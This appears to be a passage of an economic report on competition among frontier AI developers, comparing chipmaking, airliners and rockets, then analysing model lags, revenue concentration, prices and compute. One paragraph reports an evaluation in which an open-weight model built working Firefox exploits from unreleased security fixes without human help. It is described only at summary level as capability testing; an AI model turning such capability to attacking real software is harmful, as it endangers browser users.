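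SMIC has customers because Chinese companies such as Huawei have lost access to TSMC. Export controls keep it from buying EUV machines, so it uses older ones. WikiChip lists it at 5 nm even though the OECD says that generation requires EUV, which suggests that SMIC's process falls short of 5 nm or that SMIC accepts much higher costs. The OECD's figures for September 2025 put China's capacity for logic chips below 20 nm at about a quarter of Taiwan's, including any foreign-owned factories in China.

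SMIC is also the survivor of a much larger effort. ICLE reports that around a dozen prominent Chinese chip factory projects failed after spending an estimated $50 billion to $100 billion without earning any revenue. IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* says corruption and waste affected China's main state chip fund, and stresses that running a factory requires tacit knowledge, which engineers gain through years of practice and can't fully write down.

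### Copying a chip process and copying a model

Chip manufacturing is hard to copy because a rival who takes a chip apart can see its structure, but not the settings and sequence of steps that made it, or how the engineers raised the yield. In 2019, SMIC's most advanced process belonged to a generation that the leaders had introduced in 2014. Z.ai's models, by contrast, were only months behind the leading AI models in cybersecurity.

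An AI follower can learn from a leader's product through distillation, and it can use a published method without building anything physical. A government that wanted its own capable model would therefore probably need less time than Japan has needed with Rapidus. It could start by adapting an open-weight model, which has no equivalent in chipmaking.

ICLE argues that each new chip generation gives companies that have fallen behind a new chance to lead. TSMC overtook Intel, but only after more than 30 years of making chips, and no company that left the frontier has yet returned. Leadership should change more easily in AI, as long as followers stay within a few months of the leaders and can pay for the next generation of models.

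Chipmakers have a financial advantage over AI developers because their old products stay valuable. ICLE cites independent estimates that TSMC's most profitable process in 2024 was 7 nm, introduced in 2018. A frontier developer has only months to earn back what it spent on a model.

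## Case history: aircraft and aircraft engines

Chipmakers that stopped developing new processes could keep selling older chips for years, but makers of large airliners have been less able to rely on older products. In the mid-1970s, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and Airbus all sold wide-body (two-aisle) jets. Since 1997, only Boeing and Airbus have been left.

### From four makers to two

Lockheed was the first to leave the market. Its L-1011 TriStar was so similar to the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 that the two companies competed mostly on price. Lockheed built only 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) found that it sold them for less than their variable cost in almost every year. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on these sales, on top of $2.5 billion in development costs.

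McDonnell Douglas declined more slowly. Its share of the industry's order backlog, measured by value, fell from 19 per cent in 1988 to 6 per cent in 1996, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997), which reviewed Boeing's purchase of the company. The FTC, the American competition regulator, concluded that McDonnell Douglas had for decades invested far less than its rivals in new aircraft, factories and research. Sutton's theory predicts this decline for a firm that stops matching its rivals' spending on quality, although weak sales can also cause a firm to invest less.

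Neither regulator blocked the merger. Almost all of the forty airlines that spoke to the FTC's staff said McDonnell Douglas no longer influenced the market, and the Commission could find no other buyer for the company's airliner business. But a study of 52 sales contests between 1994 and 1996 found that Airbus's prices were over 7 per cent lower, relative to list price, when McDonnell Douglas took part. Airbus, which had an interest in stopping the merger, paid for the study. Mary Azcuenaga, the only FTC commissioner who dissented, wanted to pursue the case further.

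The merger raised Boeing's share of the backlog from 64 to 70 per cent and left Airbus with the other 30. The HHI rose from about 5,030 to 5,800, equivalent to a drop from 2.0 equal-sized firms to 1.7.

Airbus, the only successful entrant in this period, had government backing. Earlier state-supported efforts in Europe had failed repeatedly. The Airbus consortium, formed in 1971, divided the work among French, German, British and Spanish companies, two of them state-owned. By 1989 it had about 27 per cent of the order backlog, but after 25 years its aircraft made up only 14 per cent of the world's fleet. *China's COMAC*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, reports that the World Trade Organization later put European governments' support for Airbus at $22 billion.

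Much of this support was launch aid, in which a government lends a manufacturer money to develop a particular aircraft and the manufacturer repays the loan from that aircraft's sales. If the aircraft sells badly, the government loses money too. Launch aid therefore turns part of the manufacturer's sunk cost into a cost that rises with sales, much as foundries did for chip designers.

### What an airliner costs and when it pays

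In 1994 dollars, Benkard puts development costs at $2.5 billion for the L-1011, $3.6 billion for the Boeing 747 and $4.7 billion for the Boeing 777. The 1999 forecast for the Airbus A380 was about $10 billion.

Development costs have often exceeded the plan. Airbus launched the A380 in 2000 with a budget of about €9.5 billion, and in 2015 it put the cost at €15 billion. It stopped production in 2021 after delivering 251. To repay €15 billion, Airbus would have had to sell each aircraft for an average of about €60 million more than it cost to build, before interest.

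Press reports usually put the original budget for Boeing's 787 at around $6 billion. The aircraft entered service in 2011, more than three years late, and the early planes cost far more to build than airlines paid. Boeing carried the excess in its accounts to be recovered from later sales, and by early 2016 the balance was about $28 billion. Much of the cost of a new airliner therefore comes after the design is finished.

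A simple break-even divides the development cost by the margin on each aircraft. In 1997, Boeing put the cost of developing a new wide-body at more than $10 billion. Suppose the manufacturer makes $20 million on each aircraft, about 12 per cent of the price of a 747-400 at the time. It then has to sell

$10 billion ÷ $20 million = 500 aircraft.

The true break-even point is higher, partly because a factory has fixed costs even when it builds few aircraft. Benkard estimated these at $200 million a year for the L-1011. At 50 aircraft a year, they reduce the margin on each aircraft by $4 million and raise the break-even point to 625 aircraft, or twelve and a half years of production.

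Investors also expect a return. At 8 per cent a year, roughly the rate in Benkard's model, the return on $10 billion is $800 million a year. That is exactly what the manufacturer earns from 50 aircraft a year after paying for the factory, so it would never repay the $10 billion. At 100 aircraft a year, it would repay the money in under eight years, after about 760 aircraft. A market for 100 aircraft a year may therefore support one manufacturer but not two that split it equally.

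One good aircraft wasn't enough to compete, because airlines increasingly chose a family of aircraft first and a model second. Shared parts and cockpits save on spares and pilot training. Boeing expected airlines to spend $490 billion on large jets over the ten years from 1997. By the square-root formula, that market could support √(490/10) = 7 makers if each needed a single $10 billion programme, but only about three if each needed five.

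### Learning and forgetting

Building an airliner takes a lot of skilled manual work, and workers get faster with practice. The industry's rule of thumb is that each doubling of total output cuts the inputs per aircraft by 20 per cent. Benkard tested this in *Learning and Forgetting*, using Lockheed's records of the hours its staff spent on every L-1011. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose again, which a simple learning curve can't explain.

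Lockheed's output had swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. Benkard argued that it lost experience when production slowed and workers left. In the model, experience grows with each aircraft built and shrinks by 4 per cent a month:

E(this month) = 0.96 × E(last month) + aircraft built last month.

Labour per aircraft is proportional to E^−0.63, where E is experience, so doubling experience cuts labour by about 36 per cent. Only 96 per cent of experience survives each month, or 61 per cent over a year. Adding this retention rate to the simple learning curve removed more than three-quarters of the curve's error.

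A strike in 1977 probably explains little of the rise in labour hours per aircraft, because Lockheed was building few aircraft at the time and hours peaked again in 1980 as output was rising. The union contract probably had a larger effect. It gave senior workers first claim on better jobs, so one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. New versions of the aircraft also raised hours, since only about 70 per cent of Lockheed's experience carried over between two similar models.

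At the estimated rate of forgetting and a steady rate of production, experience settles at 25 times monthly output, or about two years' worth. This partly helps a late entrant, which has to match what the leader has built recently but not most of what it built in earlier decades.

Benkard's cost figures imply that the 112th L-1011 had a variable cost of about $63 million, of which $27 million depended on the hours worked. An entrant selling a similar aircraft at a fifth of the leader's rate would need 2.8 times as much labour per aircraft, which would raise its variable cost to about $111 million. If the leader charges $63 million and the entrant matches that price, the entrant loses about $48 million on every sale until its volume grows.

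Lockheed's prices look less foolish because selling below cost brings in orders, which give a manufacturer experience that lowers its later costs. Benkard's market model predicts that a newcomer in Lockheed's position in 1972 would have priced its aircraft at 49 per cent of the cost of building one more, and the actual figure was 48 per cent. In the model, Lockheed always had a reasonable chance of future profits, though it never made them. The model also predicts that a legal cap on any one firm's market share would usually hurt airlines, because splitting production among more makers slows each one's learning, which can raise buyers' costs by more than they gain from competition.

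These estimates come from one aircraft model that one company built half a century ago, and the industry is more automated now. But the 787's early losses suggest that the first aircraft off the line are still very expensive.

### Sharing the cost of an engine

Boeing and Airbus buy their engines from other companies. General Electric, Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney lead the development of nearly all the engines on large Western airliners, often with partners. The best-known partnership is CFM International, which General Electric and the French company now called Safran have owned equally since the 1970s. Each parent pays for and builds its own part of the engine. Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce formed a similar consortium with German and Japanese partners to make an engine for the Airbus A320.

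A consortium allows a company to take part in an engine it couldn't afford to develop alone, but the market supports no more competing engines than before, because the parents split the profit as well as the cost. Airlines get one offer from two companies. If two AI developers shared a training run, more people would keep up their skills in frontier development, but customers would still get only one model from the two.

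### China's attempt to enter

China's experience shows what it takes to enter the airliner market now. The country tried and failed to build an airliner under Mao Zedong in the 1970s, according to RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. In 2008, it created COMAC, a state-owned manufacturer. COMAC's C919, a single-aisle jet, competes with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. It first flew in 2017 and began carrying passengers in May 2023, about seven years later than COMAC had first planned.

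CSIS counted $49 billion of state-related support for COMAC by late 2016 and thought the total could have reached $72 billion by 2020. Almost all of it was loans and bonds, and some was for another aircraft, so it isn't the C919's development cost. A private investor who put in $49 billion and made $10 million per aircraft would have to sell 4,900 to break even. That is two-thirds of the single-aisle jets that COMAC expects China to buy by 2045, according to Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026).

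The money has not produced many aircraft. COMAC delivered 16 C919s in 2025 against an original target of 75. China's three big state airlines expected 33 in 2026 and had received 12 by early December. If Benkard's estimates applied to COMAC, building 16 aircraft a year would take 2.6 times as much labour per aircraft as building 75.

Supply chain problems are the main cause, including American export controls on the C919's CFM engines. CSIS found in 2020 that 48 of the aircraft's 82 main suppliers were American, counting joint ventures, and only 14 were Chinese. COMAC can't easily switch suppliers, because a regulator would have to approve the design again.

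COMAC also cannot sell the aircraft everywhere. The C919 made its first scheduled international flight in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's homegrown C919 aircraft secures over 200 orders at Airshow China* (2026), but no Western regulator had approved it by December. In July, Chen's *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (2026) reported that European test pilots had found no major hardware risks. Flight tests are part of the third of Europe's four certification steps, and Chen's sources gave no date for approval. China may be pressing Europe to move faster. Airbus has delivered aircraft late in China, and NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) attributes this to Europe's slow progress on the C919.

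Analysts disagree about how much COMAC threatens Western manufacturers. *COMAC* (2026), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, treats the company as a looming danger. CSIS wrote in 2020 that COMAC was falling further behind, and the delivery figures still support that view. But COMAC has a protected home market, and Airbus also looked weak for its first 15 years.

### A newcomer that won: reusable rockets

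By 2024, SpaceX was making about half of the world's orbital launches, in a market that had seemed at least as hard to enter as the one for airliners. In 2006, Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their American launch businesses into United Launch Alliance, which then had almost all of the US military's large launches. SpaceX, founded in 2002, failed to reach orbit three times before it succeeded in 2008. It first landed an orbital booster in 2015 and first reused one in 2017.

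SpaceX found a much cheaper way to develop rockets. NASA estimated in 2011 that SpaceX had spent about $390 million developing its first two. Using its own cost model, NASA estimated that the larger one alone would have cost about $4 billion to develop by the agency's usual methods, or $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. An estimate of the cost of entry based on the incumbents' budgets would therefore have been several times too high. Reuse then lowered the cost of each launch, and frequent launches gave SpaceX the practice that Lockheed never got.

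Government money also mattered to SpaceX, but NASA paid largely as a customer, through contracts to carry cargo to the space station. Customers also buy launches one at a time, so a satellite owner could try SpaceX once, whereas an airline that tries a new aircraft has to train pilots and stock parts for it. A company can also survive losing an early rocket that carries no people, but it may not survive losing an airliner full of passengers.

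SpaceX's success did not lead to a market of many equal firms. It broke one near-monopoly and became the dominant launch company itself.

### How frontier AI compares

Airliners, like general AI models, sell in a few large product segments. Wide-body jets made up about 60 per cent of the industry's revenue in 1997, so h was about 0.6, ten times the figure for drugs. With the α of 0.2 from the earlier example, Sutton's theory implies that the largest maker must have at least 12 per cent of sales. Boeing's share was about five times that. Research spending alone doesn't explain the gap, much of which probably comes from learning and switching costs.

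Customers can switch suppliers far more easily in AI than in aircraft. In 1996, 316 of the 561 airlines flying Western jets flew only Boeing aircraft, and an airliner can last more than 20 years. A business that uses an AI model can send its next request to a different developer, though it may have to test and adjust its software first. A better model can therefore win customers within weeks and lose them as quickly. An aircraft maker has decades to earn back its research spending.

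Lockheed's experience lay in the skills of thousands of factory workers, and even Lockheed could transfer only part of it to its next model. AI developers behind the frontier have shortcuts, such as distillation, that aircraft and chip makers lack, so they should be able to catch up much faster than COMAC has.

McDonnell Douglas's experience is more relevant to AI than Lockheed's. It kept selling updated versions of old designs and made money on spare parts while airlines gradually stopped considering it for new orders. An AI developer that skips a generation of models could likewise keep its revenue for a while as it drops out of the count of frontier developers.

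Airliners, like drugs but unlike general AI models, need a regulator's approval, although aviation regulators delegate some of the checking to manufacturers, as they did with the 737 MAX. American export controls can keep both the C919's engines and AI chips from Chinese companies. But unlike an aircraft maker changing engines, an AI developer can change chips without asking a regulator to approve its product again.

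## Market data: who builds frontier models and how far behind the followers are

In late 2026, three developers are at the frontier and at least ten are probably within a year of it, but two of them earn most of the money. A single count of AI developers can therefore be misleading, as a count of airliner makers was while McDonnell Douglas was declining.

### The developers in late 2026

The three frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described the frontier in October as a race between them. Benaich invests in AI companies, but test results support this description. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. When Benaich was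 writing, Google led the ranking on Arena, which scores models by the answers people prefer.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, is the hardest developer to classify. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reported in October that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had passed GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. But on the firm's Progress Index, which is built for comparing models over time, Kimi K3.1 Pro only matched Claude Fable 5.1, and Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99 per cent. These two results suggest that Kimi was probably behind Astra. By December, Kimi trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Whether Moonshot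 is a frontier developer or a follower depends on whether a gap of three months counts as a tie.

The table shows the wider field. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the lags for Moonshot and Amazon. The lags for Z.ai and DeepSeek come from Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The revenue figures are run rates, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

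| Developer | Latest evidence of its position | Revenue run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At the frontier | $65bn |
| OpenAI | At the frontier | $40bn |
| Google | At the frontier | No separate figure |
| Moonshot | 3 months behind overall | $1.0bn |
| DeepSeek | 4–7 months behind in cybersecurity | $1.0bn |
| Amazon | 6 months behind overall | No separate figure |
| Z.ai | 6–7 months behind in cybersecurity | $1.8bn |
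| Meta | Moonshot passed it in October | No separate figure |
| Xiaomi | Moonshot passed it in October | No separate figure |
| MiniMax | Close behind the frontier in mid-2026 | $0.8bn |
| ByteDance | No comparable lag | $4.0bn |
| Alibaba | No comparable lag | $2.4bn |

The evidence is weakest for Meta, Xiaomi and MiniMax, which have no measured lag of their own. ByteDance and Alibaba may well be within a year of the frontier too, which would bring the count to twelve. The table also leaves out xAI, which SpaceX has bought, and the French developer Mistral, for lack of comparable figures.

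### Entry and exit since 2023

No competitor matched GPT-4 when OpenAI released it in early 2023. That summer Meta released Llama 2, which the research firm SemiAnalysis judged the first open model to approach the frontier. By September 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 developers whose models beat the original GPT-4.

GPT-4 was 18 months old by then, so the count of 14 is more like the wider count than the narrow one. An equivalent count today would include every developer that has passed the best model of mid-2025, which any developer within a year of the frontier has done. That makes at least ten developers, and possibly more than 14. The narrow count, meanwhile, has risen from one to three.

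The companies in the group have changed more than their number. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024. Amazon, which made a similar deal with Adept, has since released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. DeepSeek, a start-up founded in 2023 with hedge-fund money, and Xiaomi, best known for its phones, have joined the followers.

Meta has lost ground and then regained some of it. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a page by the investment firm Wing, reports that Meta's share of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter fell below 1 per cent. Yet in October 2026 Meta had a new model, Muse Wonder, strong enough that Franzen named it among the models Moonshot had passed. No chipmaker that left the leading edge has made a similar return, though Meta could pay for its return out of advertising revenue.

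### How far behind the followers are

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 by 1 September, so Kimi was 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, at 323, was 177 days behind.

Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Its lag grew to 93 days over the next 29 days, because a follower falls a day further behind every day until it releases something better. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July and about 195 days behind when its successor arrived 100 days later. Moonshot's average lag over those 100 days was about 145 days, or nearly five months, although each model was only two or three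 months behind at release.

The average lag over time is a fairer measure of how far open-weight models trail than the lag on release day. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's general index.

Epoch AI puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, longer than Raschka's three months. Part of the difference is timing. Epoch AI published its figure on 16 October, when the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later. But timing can't explain all of it, because Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag is also shorter than its cybersecurity estimate. A general index averages many skills, so a follower can do well on it while trailing badly in one of them.

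The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and that this inflates followers' scores more than leaders'. If so, general indexes that rely on public benchmarks understate the lag.

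Followers six or seven months behind in cybersecurity still have serious abilities. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 recent Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes and, without human help, built successful attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed on Chrome.

Most measures show the lag shrinking. AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind in cybersecurity through most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in its latest tests. The newsletter Interconnects estimated in July 2026 that a gap of six to nine months had narrowed to perhaps three to five. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

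But *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. The widest gap on one measure and the narrowest on the other are a month apart because a single strong release can shift the result by months. A forecaster shouldn't put much weight on any one reading of the trend.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the leaders' models are. Epoch AI equates its four-month gap with the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses task length, which is how long a person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It estimates a lag of 4.4 months, and the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The leaders can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long.

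Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, also finds that the length of tasks open models can complete is growing faster than the leaders', doubling every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, provided the leaders' progress does not speed up. However, Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the recent trend on Epoch AI's index.

All these lags compare released models, and Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Followers have unreleased models too, so the true lag is the public lag plus however much longer leaders hold their models back than followers do. If Anthropic kept a model for four months before release and Moonshot kept one for a month,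 a public lag of three months would be a true lag of six.

Followers probably release models sooner than leaders, since they need to win customers from stronger rivals. Moonshot released Kimi's weights 12 days after announcing the model. A leader can also use an unreleased model for its own research while outsiders can't copy it. Benaich cites an internal Anthropic index on which Claude led 26 per cent of measured model research in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, though researchers still set the tasks.

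### Who earns the revenue

Capability is spread much more widely than revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. Six Chinese firms (ByteDance, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax) together earn an estimated $11.0 billion, or 10.5 per cent of what Anthropic and OpenAI earn. The estimates for the six firms come from a later Epoch AI report, summarised in Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

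The HHI for these eight firms depends on each one's share of their combined $116 billion. Anthropic has 56.0 per cent, OpenAI 34.5, ByteDance 3.4, Alibaba 2.1, Z.ai 1.6, Moonshot and DeepSeek 0.9 each, and MiniMax 0.7. Squaring the unrounded shares gives

3,140 + 1,189 + 12 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 ≈ 4,350,

which is equivalent to 2.3 equal-sized firms. American agencies would call this market highly concentrated, and Anthropic and OpenAI account for almost the whole score.

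Small errors in the Chinese figures therefore have little effect on the HHI. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports an estimate of $500 million for DeepSeek, half of Epoch AI's. Using the lower estimate raises the HHI by less than 40 points.

How companies count revenue affects which one ranks first more than it affects the HHI. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the part it receives. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that a widely repeated figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue included the full price of such sales, as Anthropic's figures do. Using $70 billion puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic but lowers the HHI only to about 4,290.

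Omitting Google is a much bigger problem, because it is one of the three frontier developers. If Google earned $40 billion from AI models, a figure chosen only for illustration, the HHI would fall to about 3,060, equivalent to 3.3 firms of equal size. ByteDance's and Alibaba's figures are also incomplete, since they mostly cover model access sold to businesses.

A rough estimate of the whole market puts outer limits on the HHI. You and Bye cite the research group Exponential View, which put total revenue from generative AI at nearly $200 billion a year. About $84 billion of that belongs to companies outside the eight. The HHI would be about 1,460 if that $84 billion were split among very many small firms, and about 3,230 if one firm had it all. The total also includes companies that sell applications rather than train models, so it covers a broader market than frontier models.

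Anthropic's rise shows that a concentrated market can still change quickly. At the start of 2025, Anthropic accounted for about 15 per cent of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. By August 2026, its share was 62 per cent, and the combined total had grown from $6.5 billion to $105 billion. Z.ai grew even faster, from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

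The Chinese firms have many users (ByteDance's Doubao app has about 380 million a month), but few of them pay, and those who do pay less than ChatGPT subscribers.

### The falling price of a given capability

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for a small fraction of a cent, a fall of roughly 725-fold, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. That is an extreme case, because 13-fold a year amounts to only about 47-fold in 18 months.

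*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall in price, of five- to tenfold a year, using benchmarks that included software engineering. Neither estimate covers the price of the best available model. The paper also attributes much of the recent progress on benchmarks to the use of more expensive models.

A lead loses its value quickly because prices fall while followers catch up. The price of a capability falls 13-fold a year, so it has roughly halved by the time a follower three months behind can offer it, and has fallen by about three-quarters after six or seven months.

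Followers don't cause all of this decline. Both o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna are OpenAI models, so the company undercut its own older product. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models are a smaller threat than they look because the leaders' models also become cheaper at any given level of performance. Epoch AI has interpreted falling prices as a sign of both competition and efficiency. Of the two, only competition would reduce developers' profits.

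Profit margins help separate the two. According to estimates used by Epoch AI and reported by Bianews, Anthropic's gross margin rose from about 40 per cent in late 2025 to about 65 per cent in 2026, even as the price of any fixed capability fell sharply. If customers spend the same total whatever the price, as in the earlier Cournot model, a firm's margin equals its market share. Anthropic's 65 per cent margin isn't far from its 56 per cent share of the eight firms' revenue.

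The followers don't fit that model. DeepSeek has a gross margin of about 45 per cent, Z.ai 26 per cent and MiniMax 18 per cent, all far above their shares of revenue. They probably sell in a partly separate market for cheaper models. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports estimates by Rhodium Group, a research firm, that most leading Chinese models cost $0.04 to $0.50 per standardised task, compared with $2 to $4 for the top Claude models. Zhou's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes price cuts of up to 99 per cent in China over six months, though at least one Chinese developer has begun charging frontier prices.

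### Do customers switch?

Customers switch readily between companies that offer the same model. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and released its weights. A day later, 12 other companies were serving the model, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. In those 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88 to 22 per cent. Its daily volume fell 70 per cent, although total use of the model rose 17 per cent.

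This is close to Bertrand competition. Z.ai had to recover the cost of training the model, but the other 26 companies did not. DeepSeek has the same problem, since it receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models, according to Zhang. Moonshot has tried to avoid it with a licence that requires larger companies selling access to Kimi K3 to sign a commercial agreement. Moonshot is seeking up to 30 per cent of the cloud companies' revenue from the model.

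The evidence on switching between different models is weaker. The investment firm Evli (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic rose from about 20 per cent in June 2025 to 48 per cent a year later. By Wing's figures, DeepSeek has 17.6 per cent of the traffic and Anthropic has 15.4 per cent. But OpenRouter's customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy, and Wing notes that OpenRouter handles far less traffic than the developers' own consumer apps. The rise could also come from new work rather than work moved from American models.

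Customers kept buying from the leaders. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Many buyers probably send routine work to cheap models and difficult work to the best one. Interconnects describes a market like this, in which a task becomes much cheaper once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

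### Are barriers to the frontier low?

These data could indicate that barriers to entry are low. Moonshot earns about a sixty-fifth as much as Anthropic but is three months behind it. Amazon and Xiaomi have also built strong models, and at least ten developers are within a year of the frontier.

If a three-month lag made little difference to customers, competition from followers should have forced Anthropic to cut its margin, but the margin rose. The followers have never held a clear lead, and MiniMax and Z.ai spent only a small fraction of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. It seems more likely that capability spreads widely within months, while revenue and compute remain concentrated among the few developers that reach each new level first.

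This would change if the best model stopped being worth paying extra for. Mozilla found that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. If most of the work customers pay models to do stays below that length, they will have less reason to buy the leaders' models, and the leaders will struggle to finance the next generation.

The wider count may be less stable than the narrow one, because many followers depend on investors. MiniMax spent 2.5 times its revenue on R&D in the first half of 2026. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of the year, up from about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. Their combined revenue run rate is $4.6 billion. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) concludes that further expansion by Chinese AI firms probably depends on the stock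 market. A sharp fall in share prices could therefore remove several followers while leaving all three frontier developers in place.

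## Evidence on chips, power and capital as the bottleneck

Meta and SpaceX have spent heavily on AI without joining the three frontier developers, and Moonshot is close behind them on far less money. An input is the bottleneck for an organisation outside the frontier if more of that input alone, at today's price, would let the organisation reach the frontier.

The words "at today's price" separate a shortage of chips from a shortage of capital. A company is short of capital if enough chips are available at that price but it can't afford them, and short of chips if it has the money but can't find a seller. If it has both and still trails, it lacks something else, such as researchers or data. Two companies can therefore have different bottlenecks at the same time.

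### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
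|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents, mostly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company, plus some renting |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Own data centres |

Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute and has since released the model with the highest score on Epoch AI's index. Meta had almost as much compute as Anthropic, and possibly more, since the estimated ranges overlap heavily, yet it was losing ground at the time. Compute on this scale may be necessary to lead, but it isn't sufficient.

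The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's installed total at roughly 16 million if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The five used between 38 and 51 per cent of that total, and the rest would have been enough for another five to eight developers of Anthropic's size.

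Those other chips are already in use, for example to choose what people see on social media, run open-weight models and serve ordinary cloud customers. A new developer would have to outbid these users. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were probably the cause. Chips were expensive and slow to arrive that year, but American companies willing to pay could still get them. Anthropic, for example, bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute at a premium in the third quarter.

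### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three have also invested in Anthropic, buy its models and develop competing ones. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

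The investments and the purchases are linked. According to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, with most of the new money depending on milestones. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Amazon would therefore receive about three dollars in sales for every dollar it invests, although it must supply the computing capacity.

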